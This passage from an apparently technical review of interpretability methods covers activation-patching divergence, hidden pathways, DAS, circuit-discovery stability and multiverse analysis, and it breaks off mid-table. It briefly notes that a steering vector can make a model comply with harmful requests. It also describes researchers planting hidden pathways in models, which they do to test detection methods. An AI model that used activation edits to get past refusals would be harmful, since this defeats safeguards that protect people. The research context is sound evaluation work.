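Grant and colleagues propose a practical test for cases where a divergence counts as harmless only if it lies in the behavioural null space. The test finds the natural activations nearest to the patched one, fits a flat surface through them, and takes the part of the patched activation that lies off this surface. It then adds that part to other natural activations. If the model's outputs barely change, the test classifies the divergence as harmless. Grant and colleagues warn that the test is only an approximation.

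### A patch that works through a silent unit

Divergence is harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. This is a unit, direction or small circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output during an intervention. Their example is a network with four inputs and three hidden units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

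unit 3 = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network adds up the three units and outputs "class A" if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural inputs, which average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. Mean-difference patching therefore adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to a class-B input to turn it into class A.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
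| Class A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to class A, so an experimenter looking only at the output would count two successes. In case 1, the answer changes entirely because of unit 3, which receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. This unit is zero on all four natural inputs, but it switches on here because the patch makes the fourth input negative, which never happens naturally. The network does not use unit 3 to recognise class A, so this success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises it.

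In case 2, the answer changes through unit 1, which also responds to a natural class-A input. The three hidden units have exactly the same values as in class A, case 1, but the input that produced them is unnatural. Unit 1 receives 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25. The third term comes from the fourth input, which is zero in both natural class-A inputs. Without that term, unit 1 would stay at zero and the patch would fail. Checking for normally silent units, as Grant and colleagues suggest, would catch case 1 but miss case 2.

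An appendix to their paper gives an example in which every unit is normally active. A network computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so they cancel. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1 and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Patching only h₂ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. This is exactly the second input's output, so h₂ appears to carry the answer, although naturally it has no net effect. Grant and colleagues think that such perfect cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

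### Projecting the patch back onto natural activations

Grant and colleagues check that divergence caused the false success in case 1 by moving the patched input to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, which contains every weighted average of natural class-A inputs. In this case, the hull is the line segment between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). After the move, unit 3 is inactive and the output is no longer class A. They take this to confirm that the patch had worked only because it was unnatural.

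They are right about case 1, but this control is weak evidence for it. The nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the class-A average. The network gives it a total of 0:

- Unit 1 receives 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0.
- Unit 2 receives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.
- Unit 3 receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

So the network does not classify the average of class A as class A. The average is inside the hull, but no natural input produces it. Its total is zero, while every other point on the line has a total above zero. The patched input from case 2 moves to the same point and also loses its class-A answer, so the control gives the same result whether the patch used a silent unit or a normal one. The better evidence about case 1 is that unit 3 is zero on every natural input.

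If natural activations lie only on a circle, averaging two different ones also produces an unnatural activation, because the average falls inside the circle. For example, on a circle of radius r centred at the origin, the midpoint between (r, 0) and (0, r) is only about 0.71r from the centre.

### The same patch in another context

A divergent activation may also have no visible effect in the contexts that an experimenter tests, but change the output elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To illustrate it, they extend the network with a context value v₄, a class C and a final layer:

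score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

score for B = 0.25

score for C = unit 3 + v₄ − 1

The network gives the answer with the highest score, and it chooses A if A and B tie. In the patched case 1, unit 3 is 0.5 and the other units are zero. A and B both score 0.25, so the answer is A, as intended. But C scores 0.5 + v₄ − 1 = v₄ − 0.5, so the same patch makes the network answer C when v₄ exceeds 0.75.

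Without the patch, unit 3 is zero and C scores only v₄ − 1. Grant and colleagues note that v₄ would not naturally lead to class C below 1. But B always scores 0.25, so C needs a v₄ above 1.25 to win. When v₄ is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched network therefore gives an answer it would not give on any of the four natural inputs. An experimenter who only tried values of v₄ below 0.75 would not see this.

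Researchers cannot test an intervention in every possible context. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null space and try their interventions in several contexts.

### Training DAS to stay closer

DAS normally learns from the model's output alone, so it has no reason to prefer natural activations. Grant and colleagues add a second training objective, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which comes from earlier work by Grant. For each patch, the experimenter finds natural activations that already have the variable values the patch is meant to produce, and averages them to get a target, h_CL. The loss for a patched activation ĥ is

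CL loss = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction.

Adding a small amount of this loss to Boundless DAS in the 7-billion-parameter model reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. The dataset rarely contained natural activations with the right combination of values, so Grant and colleagues had to generate inputs that produced them. Generating such inputs could be difficult for less artificial tasks.

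They then trained with only a modified loss, applied just to the directions that carry the variables. They tested this on a small network that sorted artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions into ten classes. On held-out classes, the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions was 0.032 with ordinary DAS and 0.007 with the CL loss. Accuracy was similar (0.997 and 0.999).

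The CL loss helped more when DAS was trained on one group of classes and tested on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance during training predicted lower accuracy on the new group (R² = 0.73), but the slope was only −0.34. At that rate, reducing the distance by 0.025, as in the first test, would correspond to a gain of less than one percentage point. The runs also used three different combinations of losses, so the regression cannot separate the effect of distance from other differences between them.

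Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. The modified loss has worked only in simple artificial settings, and it penalises harmless and harmful divergence alike. It also relies on averages, which is a problem in their own four-input network. If class is the only variable there, the target for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network does not classify as class A.

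### Learning the shape of natural activations

To model the natural distribution in more detail, Luo and colleagues trained diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, on a billion activations from Llama models. They correct a steered activation by mixing it with random noise and having the diffusion model remove the noise, which moves the activation towards states that the language model produces. More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the original edit.

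The diffusion models reproduced the natural distribution of activations better than SAEs. In the smaller Llama model, activations that the largest diffusion model generated from pure noise had a Fréchet distance of 0.53, compared with 1.99 for SAE reconstructions. When Luo and colleagues steered Llama 8B models, the correction made the text more fluent at the same strength of effect. They conclude that some failures of SAE steering come from unnatural activations and not only from badly chosen directions.

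Correcting the activation with the diffusion model is useful for controlling a model, but it complicates experiments about mechanisms. The corrected activation differs from the original by more than the vector under study, so the result can't be attributed to that vector alone. The diffusion model also processes one token at a time, so it cannot detect an unnatural combination of activations across tokens.

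*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) avoids the problem with averages by fitting a curved surface to the natural activations and moving along it instead of in a straight line. On the circle, this would mean following the arc from (r, 0) to (0, r), where every point is at distance r from the origin. The method depends on how well the surface fits the natural activations.

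### Right answers from planted pathways

These methods all assess an activation at the place where the experimenter changes it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found that such measurements mostly cannot identify harmful divergence.

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen planted pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway switches on only when activity in a particular direction exceeds the highest value it reaches on any of the study's prompts. The pathways therefore don't change the models' answers to those prompts, but an intervention can switch them on by pushing activity past that value. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions in all, and tested the planted pathways on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and matching a verb to its subject. An intervention succeeded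 for the wrong reason if it produced the intended answer only with the planted pathways switched on.

Liu and Chen scored each detection method by how often it would rank a random wrong-reason success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-reason successes tended to look more natural than genuine ones. Neither this measure nor distance from a surface fitted to nearby activations scored above 0.62 on any task. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can alter the answer after a small, ordinary-looking change, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. The test that Grant and colleagues proposed did better in some settings, but its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

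Their own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines the layers after the intervention. It repeats the run while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer:

HPC = (logit difference before the limits − logit difference after) / typical natural logit difference

HPC is 1 if an intervention produces a logit difference of 4, the limits reduce it to 1, and the typical difference on natural prompts is 3. HPC was between 0.82 and 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. Liu and Chen call these results a sanity check because they designed those pathways so that this kind of test would detect them.

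The harder test used pathways that kept every neuron within its natural range but combined their values in an unnatural way, much like case 2 in the four-input network. HPC scored 0.39 to 0.70 on this test in the three larger models. Moving the later activations onto a surface fitted to natural activations before applying the limits raised most of these scores to 0.73 to 0.85. However, no method reliably beat chance on the pronoun task in Qwen.

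DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with the visible kinds of planted pathway present, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but 47–76% in Qwen. High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the natural mechanism if an easier pathway exists.

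Penalising unnatural activity in later layers during training largely prevented this in GPT-2. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that depended on visible planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was less effective when DAS was barred from the directions that carry the genuine signal. It then lowered the success rate on the pronoun task by 4.5 to 49 percentage points, depending on the kind of visible pathway, but at least 92% of the remaining successes came from those pathways.

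Planting pathways shows what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it happens. Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successes from ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and DAS scored above 1. The main exception was DAS in Qwen after they barred it from the strongest directions. On the verb task, 49 of its 154 successes then scored above 1, but Liu and Chen cannot confirm that these used a hidden pathway, partly because later layers may compensate for the limits.

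The low rate for ordinary methods is only partly reassuring. In the models with planted pathways, a score above 1 detected 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded for the wrong reason through visible pathways, but no more than 2.6% of those that did so through unnatural combinations. HPC also doesn't account for pathways that run through attention or other token positions.

The exact numbers may also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, with the same code and random seed, the number of wrong-reason successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853.

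### What unnatural activations can still show

Some experiments need unnatural activations. Researchers use noising and circuit ablation to disrupt a model deliberately, and Ahmad and colleagues did so by reversing a signal.

Liu and Chen accept unnatural activity in later layers when the claim is only that changing some direction is sufficient to control the output. Grant and colleagues similarly think that many practical projects can rely on a large enough set of test interventions, even though any divergence outside the null space could mislead someone seeking a complete account of the model.

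The same distinction matters for safety tests. If adding a vector makes a model comply with harmful requests, anyone who can modify its activations can exploit that, even if the model would never produce the resulting activations itself. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that a user who can only type prompts could also make the model comply. A prompt might still produce the same harmful answer through different activations, so developers have to test prompts separately.

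## Circuits rediscovered from new samples of the same data

Most of the disagreements so far arose because researchers changed the intervention, but a circuit can also change when they keep the method fixed and only draw new prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) ran the same automated search on many resampled versions of each dataset. Pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Some of that instability seems to come from the models, and some comes from the search method. Some of the circuits also explained little of the model's behaviour.

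### Scoring every edge

An automated search scores every edge on each prompt, averages each edge's scores over the prompts, and selects the edges with the largest averages. Méloux and colleagues point out that this makes a circuit a statistical estimate. The average over the prompts in a dataset estimates the average over all prompts of that kind, so another sample will give a slightly different result.

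The exact score is the effect of noising one edge:

exact score = M(clean prompt, edge carries z′) − M(clean prompt)

Here M is a metric such as the logit difference, and z′ is the value that the edge carries on the corrupted prompt. The exact method needs two runs for each edge on each prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 1,000 prompts take about 65 million runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) predicts the result from a gradient instead:

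EAP score = (z′ − z) · ∇M(clean prompt)

The edge carries z on the clean prompt, and ∇M is the rate at which M changes with the input of the receiving component. Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt are enough to score every edge. But the prediction assumes that M changes at a constant rate from z to z′.

Suppose M equals an edge's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher values. The edge carries 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching it lowers M from 1 to 0, so the exact score is −1. But the gradient is zero at the clean value of 3, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0 and will probably leave it out of the circuit.

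Hanna and colleagues designed EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) to avoid this problem. It averages the gradient over m blends of the corrupted input x′ and the clean input x:

EAP-IG score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇M(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

If the edge value changes evenly across five blends, the edge in the example takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, so the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This is still wrong, but the search will now detect the edge. The score approaches −1 as the number of blends increases.

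Hanna and colleagues build a circuit from the scores by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those that feed a component already in the circuit. They use absolute scores so that the circuit can include edges that work against the right answer, which are also part of the mechanism.

### How far the estimates fall short of exact patching

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits built from exact patching scores with circuits built from two approximations, EAP and EAP-IG, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On indirect object identification, exact patching quickly gave circuits with faithfulness above 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. The gap appeared when they scored edges by logit difference but not when they used KL divergence. On a gender bias test, both approximations trailed exact patching only for circuits of up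 to 500 edges, and both still passed 0.8.

The choice of approximation mattered more on other tasks. EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits for comparing years and by at least 0.2 on matching capitals to countries. On subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained about 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP, which all the other methods found.

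Exact patching did not always produce the most faithful circuit. When the task was to name a word's category, one version of EAP-IG produced a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, and neither circuit built from exact scores was as faithful. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored well by omitting heads that hurt performance. Exact patching can also miss backups because it tests each edge separately.

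EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. However, EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG's ranking was better mainly among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

### Measuring the overlap between two circuits

Studies of stability usually compare circuits with the Jaccard index:

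J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

If two circuits have 10 edges each and share 6, they contain 14 different edges between them, so J = 6/14 = 0.43. The index is therefore lower than the fraction of each circuit's edges that the two share, which is 0.6 here. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.56 means that they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.8 means about 89%.

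The index counts every edge equally, so losing an edge that hardly matters lowers it as much as losing one that breaks the circuit. Hanna and colleagues give an extreme case for components instead of edges. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-built circuit for indirect objects had a faithfulness of 0%. A low index can also exaggerate the difference between two circuits that differ only in minor edges.

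### One hundred resamples

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, matching verbs to their subjects and comparing years.

They first computed exact scores for every edge in GPT-2 small on the first and last of these tasks. An edge's score typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean, so the same edge could matter a lot on one prompt and much less on another. EAP's scores were smaller on average and varied less in absolute terms, but an edge's standard deviation was often larger than its mean.

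The average can be reliable despite this variation between prompts. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of only about 3%. But even an error that small matters when the search has to choose between edges with similar averages. If two edges have true averages of 1.00 and 1.02, each with an independent error of 3%, a sample will rank them in the wrong order about a third of the time. If the cutoff then falls between them, the circuit will include the wrong edge.

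Méloux and colleagues then tested whole circuits found with EAP-IG. They reran the search on 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, drawing as many prompts as the dataset contains but allowing repeats. They also ran it on freshly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The average Jaccard index was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for fresh datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. All three are below 0.8, the minimum that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for a stable circuit, although the last two are only slightly below it.

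The paraphrase average leaves out subject-verb agreement. On the five combinations of model and task given all three tests, the averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the bootstrap looks even worse.

### Why did fresh data give steadier circuits?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the kind of prompt. But this doesn't explain why fresh datasets gave more stable circuits, because they contain sampling noise too. A bootstrap resample of a large dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them repeated, and the repeats make its averages about as noisy as those from a fresh dataset of the same size, which is why statisticians use the bootstrap. If anything, fresh datasets should give less stable circuits, since the kind of prompt might also shift.

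The results for each model and task suggest that the two tests differed in some other way. In the table, error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Model and task | Jaccard index, bootstrap | Jaccard index, fresh data | Error, bootstrap | Error, fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 0.67 | 0.88 | 11% | 3% |
| Llama, indirect objects | 0.39 | 0.86 | 66% | 15% |
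| Llama Instruct, indirect objects | 0.34 | 0.76 | 69% | 22% |
| Llama, comparing years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 21% | 24% |
| Llama Instruct, comparing years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 21% | 18% |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8% | 6% |
| Llama, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 80% | 77% |
| Llama Instruct, verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | 75% | 74% |

On the indirect-object task, Llama's circuits had an error of 66% under the bootstrap and 15% on fresh data. Resampling alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, because the error varied by only about 5 points between bootstrap circuits. The two tests probably used different prompts, dataset sizes or circuit sizes. A difference in dataset size would also explain the results on the year-comparison task, where the errors were similar but the circuits varied much less on fresh data.

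The bootstrap figure is therefore good evidence that these circuits depend on the sample, but weak evidence that resampling changes circuits more than paraphrasing does.

### Circuits that explain little

In a separate experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the search settings. The table shows their results for indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The last column compares each of the seven circuits with their median circuit.

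| Scoring method | Aggregation | Replacement value | Edges | Error | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 3 | 69% | 0.286 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 7 | 69% | 0.182 |
| EAP-IG | Median | Corrupted prompt | 6 | 69% | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Mean | 7 | 72% | 0.182 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Mean for each position | 6 | 82% | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations instead of inputs | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 12 | 69% | 0.125 |
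| Gradient at the clean and corrupted inputs only | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 9 | 69% | 0.071 |

The two circuits have 9 and 6 edges and share one of their 14 distinct edges, so the index of 0.071 reflects almost complete disagreement. Because the circuits are small, sharing two more edges would raise the index to 0.25.

More importantly, none of these circuits reproduces the model's behaviour. Each gives a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The five tested with values from the corrupted prompt have the same error to the nearest percentage point, although they range from 3 to 12 edges and the edges are mostly different. The choice of edges apparently made very little difference to the output. If so, the methods disagreed about which few edges to put in a circuit that was far too small, and that is weak evidence about whether they would agree on a good one. Scoring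 an empty circuit would show whether these edges contribute anything.

The results for the year-comparison task are more worrying. Most of those circuits differed from the model on only about 20% of prompts, yet one circuit with 10 edges shared 3 of them with the median circuit, which had 28, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. Even on this task, five different circuits had the same error.

Very small circuits can also make a method look more stable than it is. GPT-2 small's circuit for verb agreement had a stability score of 1.00, but with most settings it consisted of a single edge. Without this result, the bootstrap average falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

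Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the Jaccard index may hide a stable core in a circuit, and their data give this some support. They varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for comparing years in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. Of these, 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and the other 457 were included less consistently. This pattern could arise because several circuits fit the data equally well (non-identifiability), but Méloux and colleagues note that instability does not prove this, since noise could also be responsible.

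### A closer approximation

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of the instability to EAP-IG itself. (This is not the Wu who defended DAS.) EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the edge's value, which gives every blend of the two inputs the same weight. But an edge's value may hardly move between some blends and jump between others. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by how far the value moves at that step:

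CEAP score = Σₖ ∇M(xₖ) · (zₖ₊₁ − zₖ)

The inputs xₖ run from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and zₖ is the edge's value at each input. The sign is the opposite of EAP's, but the search doesn't depend on sign.

The earlier edge's value affects M only up to 1. Suppose the value rises from 0 to 1 over the first two thirds of the path, then from 1 to 3 over the last third. The gradient is 1 for the first two thirds and 0 for the last third, so with many blends EAP-IG's score has a size of 3 × 2/3 = 2, twice the true effect. CEAP gives the correct value, 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1.

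Wu and colleagues prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, while EAP-IG may not. The residual stream is such a sum, but later components respond to it nonlinearly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that CEAP's ranking will match exact patching's in a full transformer.

To test stability, Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task and compared the four resulting circuits. They did this for two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, one sentence template at a time. CEAP's Jaccard index was higher than EAP-IG's or about the same, and its circuits were about equally faithful. They describe the improvement as substantial, but in some settings there was evidently little or none. The comparison was fair because both methods used 200 blends, but this took much more computation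 than the 5 blends that Hanna and colleagues had found sufficient for EAP-IG.

A better approximation, such as CEAP, can remove the noise that approximation adds, but not the variation between prompts that also appeared in the exact scores in GPT-2 small.

### Different sentences, different circuits

Wu and colleagues tested one possible source of this variation by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They report that circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and for the other tasks.

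If a dataset mixes two such templates equally, an edge that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Mixed templates can therefore produce much of the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured on some tasks. They can't explain all of it, because the standard prompts for comparing years share a single template, and the exact scores on those prompts varied too.

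Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also warn that changing a circuit found on some templates may not control the model on others. In one case, they patched in a circuit from another prompt to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones.

Some of the templates for verb agreement pose different problems. In a sentence that begins "The keys from the cabinets", the verb must agree with the first noun, so the model has to carry information forward from an earlier word. In "The farmers said the key", the next verb must agree with the last word the model has read. It would not be surprising if these needed different attention heads. The researchers see the separate circuits as a sign that models use redundant algorithms where one would do, but differences between the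 templates could also explain them.

The averages from Méloux and colleagues also look more encouraging, since paraphrasing gave the highest overlap of the three tests. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets. Averaging over a steady mixture of templates can produce the same circuit every time even if no single prompt uses all of it.

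Wu and colleagues also examined models that OpenAI researchers had trained with most weights set to zero, which tends to shrink circuits. With fewer nonzero weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The extra overlap may therefore arise only because a small network has to reuse its parts.

### Enormous errors on single prompts

Wu and colleagues also examined the extreme scores that Miller and colleagues had found on single prompts in 2024. They argue that these scores come mainly from how researchers define the measure. They use unfaithfulness, the distance of a circuit's faithfulness from 1. Its denominator is the full model's effect, which is the change in the metric from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. When that denominator is near zero, a small error can produce a very large score, as with the percentages for the indirect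 object circuit.

Wu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, prompts with small effects tended to have high unfaithfulness, even though the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on them. Finding a separate circuit for each prompt did not remove the extreme scores, so averaging over prompts was not the main cause. The measure also behaved erratically as circuits grew. For one prompt, unfaithfulness rose from 0.267 with 31 edges to about 80 with a larger circuit.

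Small denominators explain only part of the poor scores. When the model responds more strongly to a prompt, the most important edges contribute much more, while the minor ones contribute only slightly more. Wu and colleagues call this selective contribution scaling. A circuit of fixed size therefore captures a smaller share of the total on a prompt with a weak response, so part of its poor score reflects a real shortfall, even though the amount it misses is small.

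They consider the variation largely harmless. That seems right for scores in the thousands of percent, but a few prompts with tiny denominators can't explain the wide spread Miller and colleagues found among ordinary prompts.

### Keeping only the edges that survive resampling

CEAP tries to make each score more accurate. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, accept noisy scores and discard the edges whose place in the circuit depends on the sample. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

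1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the discovery method on whatever is left.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge enters the circuit.
3. Keep an edge if there is strong statistical evidence that it enters more than a share τ of the time, such as 95%. Rule it out if it stays out that often. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

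They prove a guarantee for every edge that the procedure keeps or rules out. With 99.9% confidence, the decision survives any combination of up to r added, removed or replaced prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. With p = 0.99, it is 59.

Anani and colleagues' proof shows that most runs will still vote the same way about each edge. This is weaker than the guarantee they state, which is that the certified circuit stays the same. With r = 1 and p = 0.6, changing one prompt could lower an edge's share of the votes by as much as 0.4, from 0.96 to 0.56. The edge would still have a majority but would no longer reach 95%, so a full rerun could abstain and drop it.

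In GPT-2 small, certified EAP-IG circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 58% fewer edges on the indirect-object task, 38% fewer on a harder version of that task and 75% fewer on the year-comparison task. On altered prompts for the harder task, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. These circuits are far larger than most in the study by Méloux and colleagues. The indirect-object circuit keeps about 4,200 edges, or 12.9% of the model's total.

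The largest guarantees rely on an extreme setting, p = 0.99. The language datasets had 100 prompts, so a typical run at this setting uses about one prompt, and more than a third of runs would use none. The guarantee then depends partly on what the discovery method returns when it has no data. To pass this test, an edge must matter for nearly every prompt taken individually, which would exclude edges that serve only one of several templates.

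Repeating the search on new samples takes only modest computing time if researchers save the score for each example and reuse it. On an image classifier, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds with saved scores and about 17 minutes without them, compared with 1 second for a single ordinary search. The same shortcut should work for EAP-IG, which also averages scores over examples. However, the procedure needs more data. With only 50 images per class, large values of r noticeably reduced accuracy, but this loss disappeared with 1,000 images per class.

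The certificate covers only changes to the dataset. If EAP-IG consistently scores an important edge near zero, the procedure will exclude that edge with high confidence.

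## Thousands of defensible analyses of one behaviour

Besides the prompts, Mahale varied the search method, the ablation, the metric and the cutoff, running thousands of combinations on one task. Mahale then turned each resulting circuit into a short statement about how GPT-2 small performs the task. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that differences between circuits can be superficial, because circuits with different edges often carry out the same computation.

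### Several correct explanations of one network

Some disagreement would remain even if researchers could measure every effect exactly. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if perfect data would leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues concluded in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that explanations of neural networks are generally not identifiable in this sense. They trained networks on logical functions and kept them small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

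Makou and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies. One finds a circuit and then works out which algorithm it runs. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for it inside the network, as DAS does. Both produced many explanations that met the field's usual criteria. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. They note that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

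An invented network with four hidden units shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and has to detect whether they differ. It adds the activations of units 1, 3 and 4, subtracts the activation of unit 2, and outputs "different" if the total is above 0.5.

| A, B | Unit 1: A or B | Unit 2: A and B | Unit 3: A but not B | Unit 4: B but not A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
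| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 16 ways to keep some of the units and set the others to zero, six give the right answer on all four inputs. The two smallest circuits are the pair of units 1 and 2 and the pair of units 3 and 4, which have no unit in common and use different algorithms. Units 1 and 2 compute whether at least one input is on but not both, while units 3 and 4 detect the two possible mismatches separately. Both circuits would fail the completeness test that Chen and colleagues proposed, since removing either pair leaves the other working. But a study that only looked for a small, faithful circuit could report either one.

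Méloux, Maniu and colleagues discuss two responses. Researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the network, even if others work equally well. If they want a unique explanation, they need stricter criteria, such as requiring several kinds of evidence to agree.

### 15,840 analyses of one task

Psychologists had already used multiverse analysis to address the problem of analysts reaching different conclusions from the same data. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes it as testing a set of defensible combinations of analytic choices to see how robust an effect is. Mahale applied the method to circuit discovery on the indirect object task. The motivation was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written an incompatible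 one.

Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. The plan covered seven kinds of choice, and every option came from a published implementation. Ablations and the source of their replacement values share a row in the table below because two of the seven ablations do not use a corrupted prompt.

| Choice | Options that ran |
|---|---|
| What the search optimises | 6 (a seventh crashed) |
| Ablation and source of replacement values | 22 combinations |
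| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |
| Metric | 4 |
| Size threshold | 3 |

Multiplying these gives 15,840 specifications, or complete sets of choices. In 8,279 of them, the threshold excluded every edge, leaving 7,561 that produced a circuit. A fixed program, not a language model, then wrote a statement about each circuit, recording which third of the model's layers dominated and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

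| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
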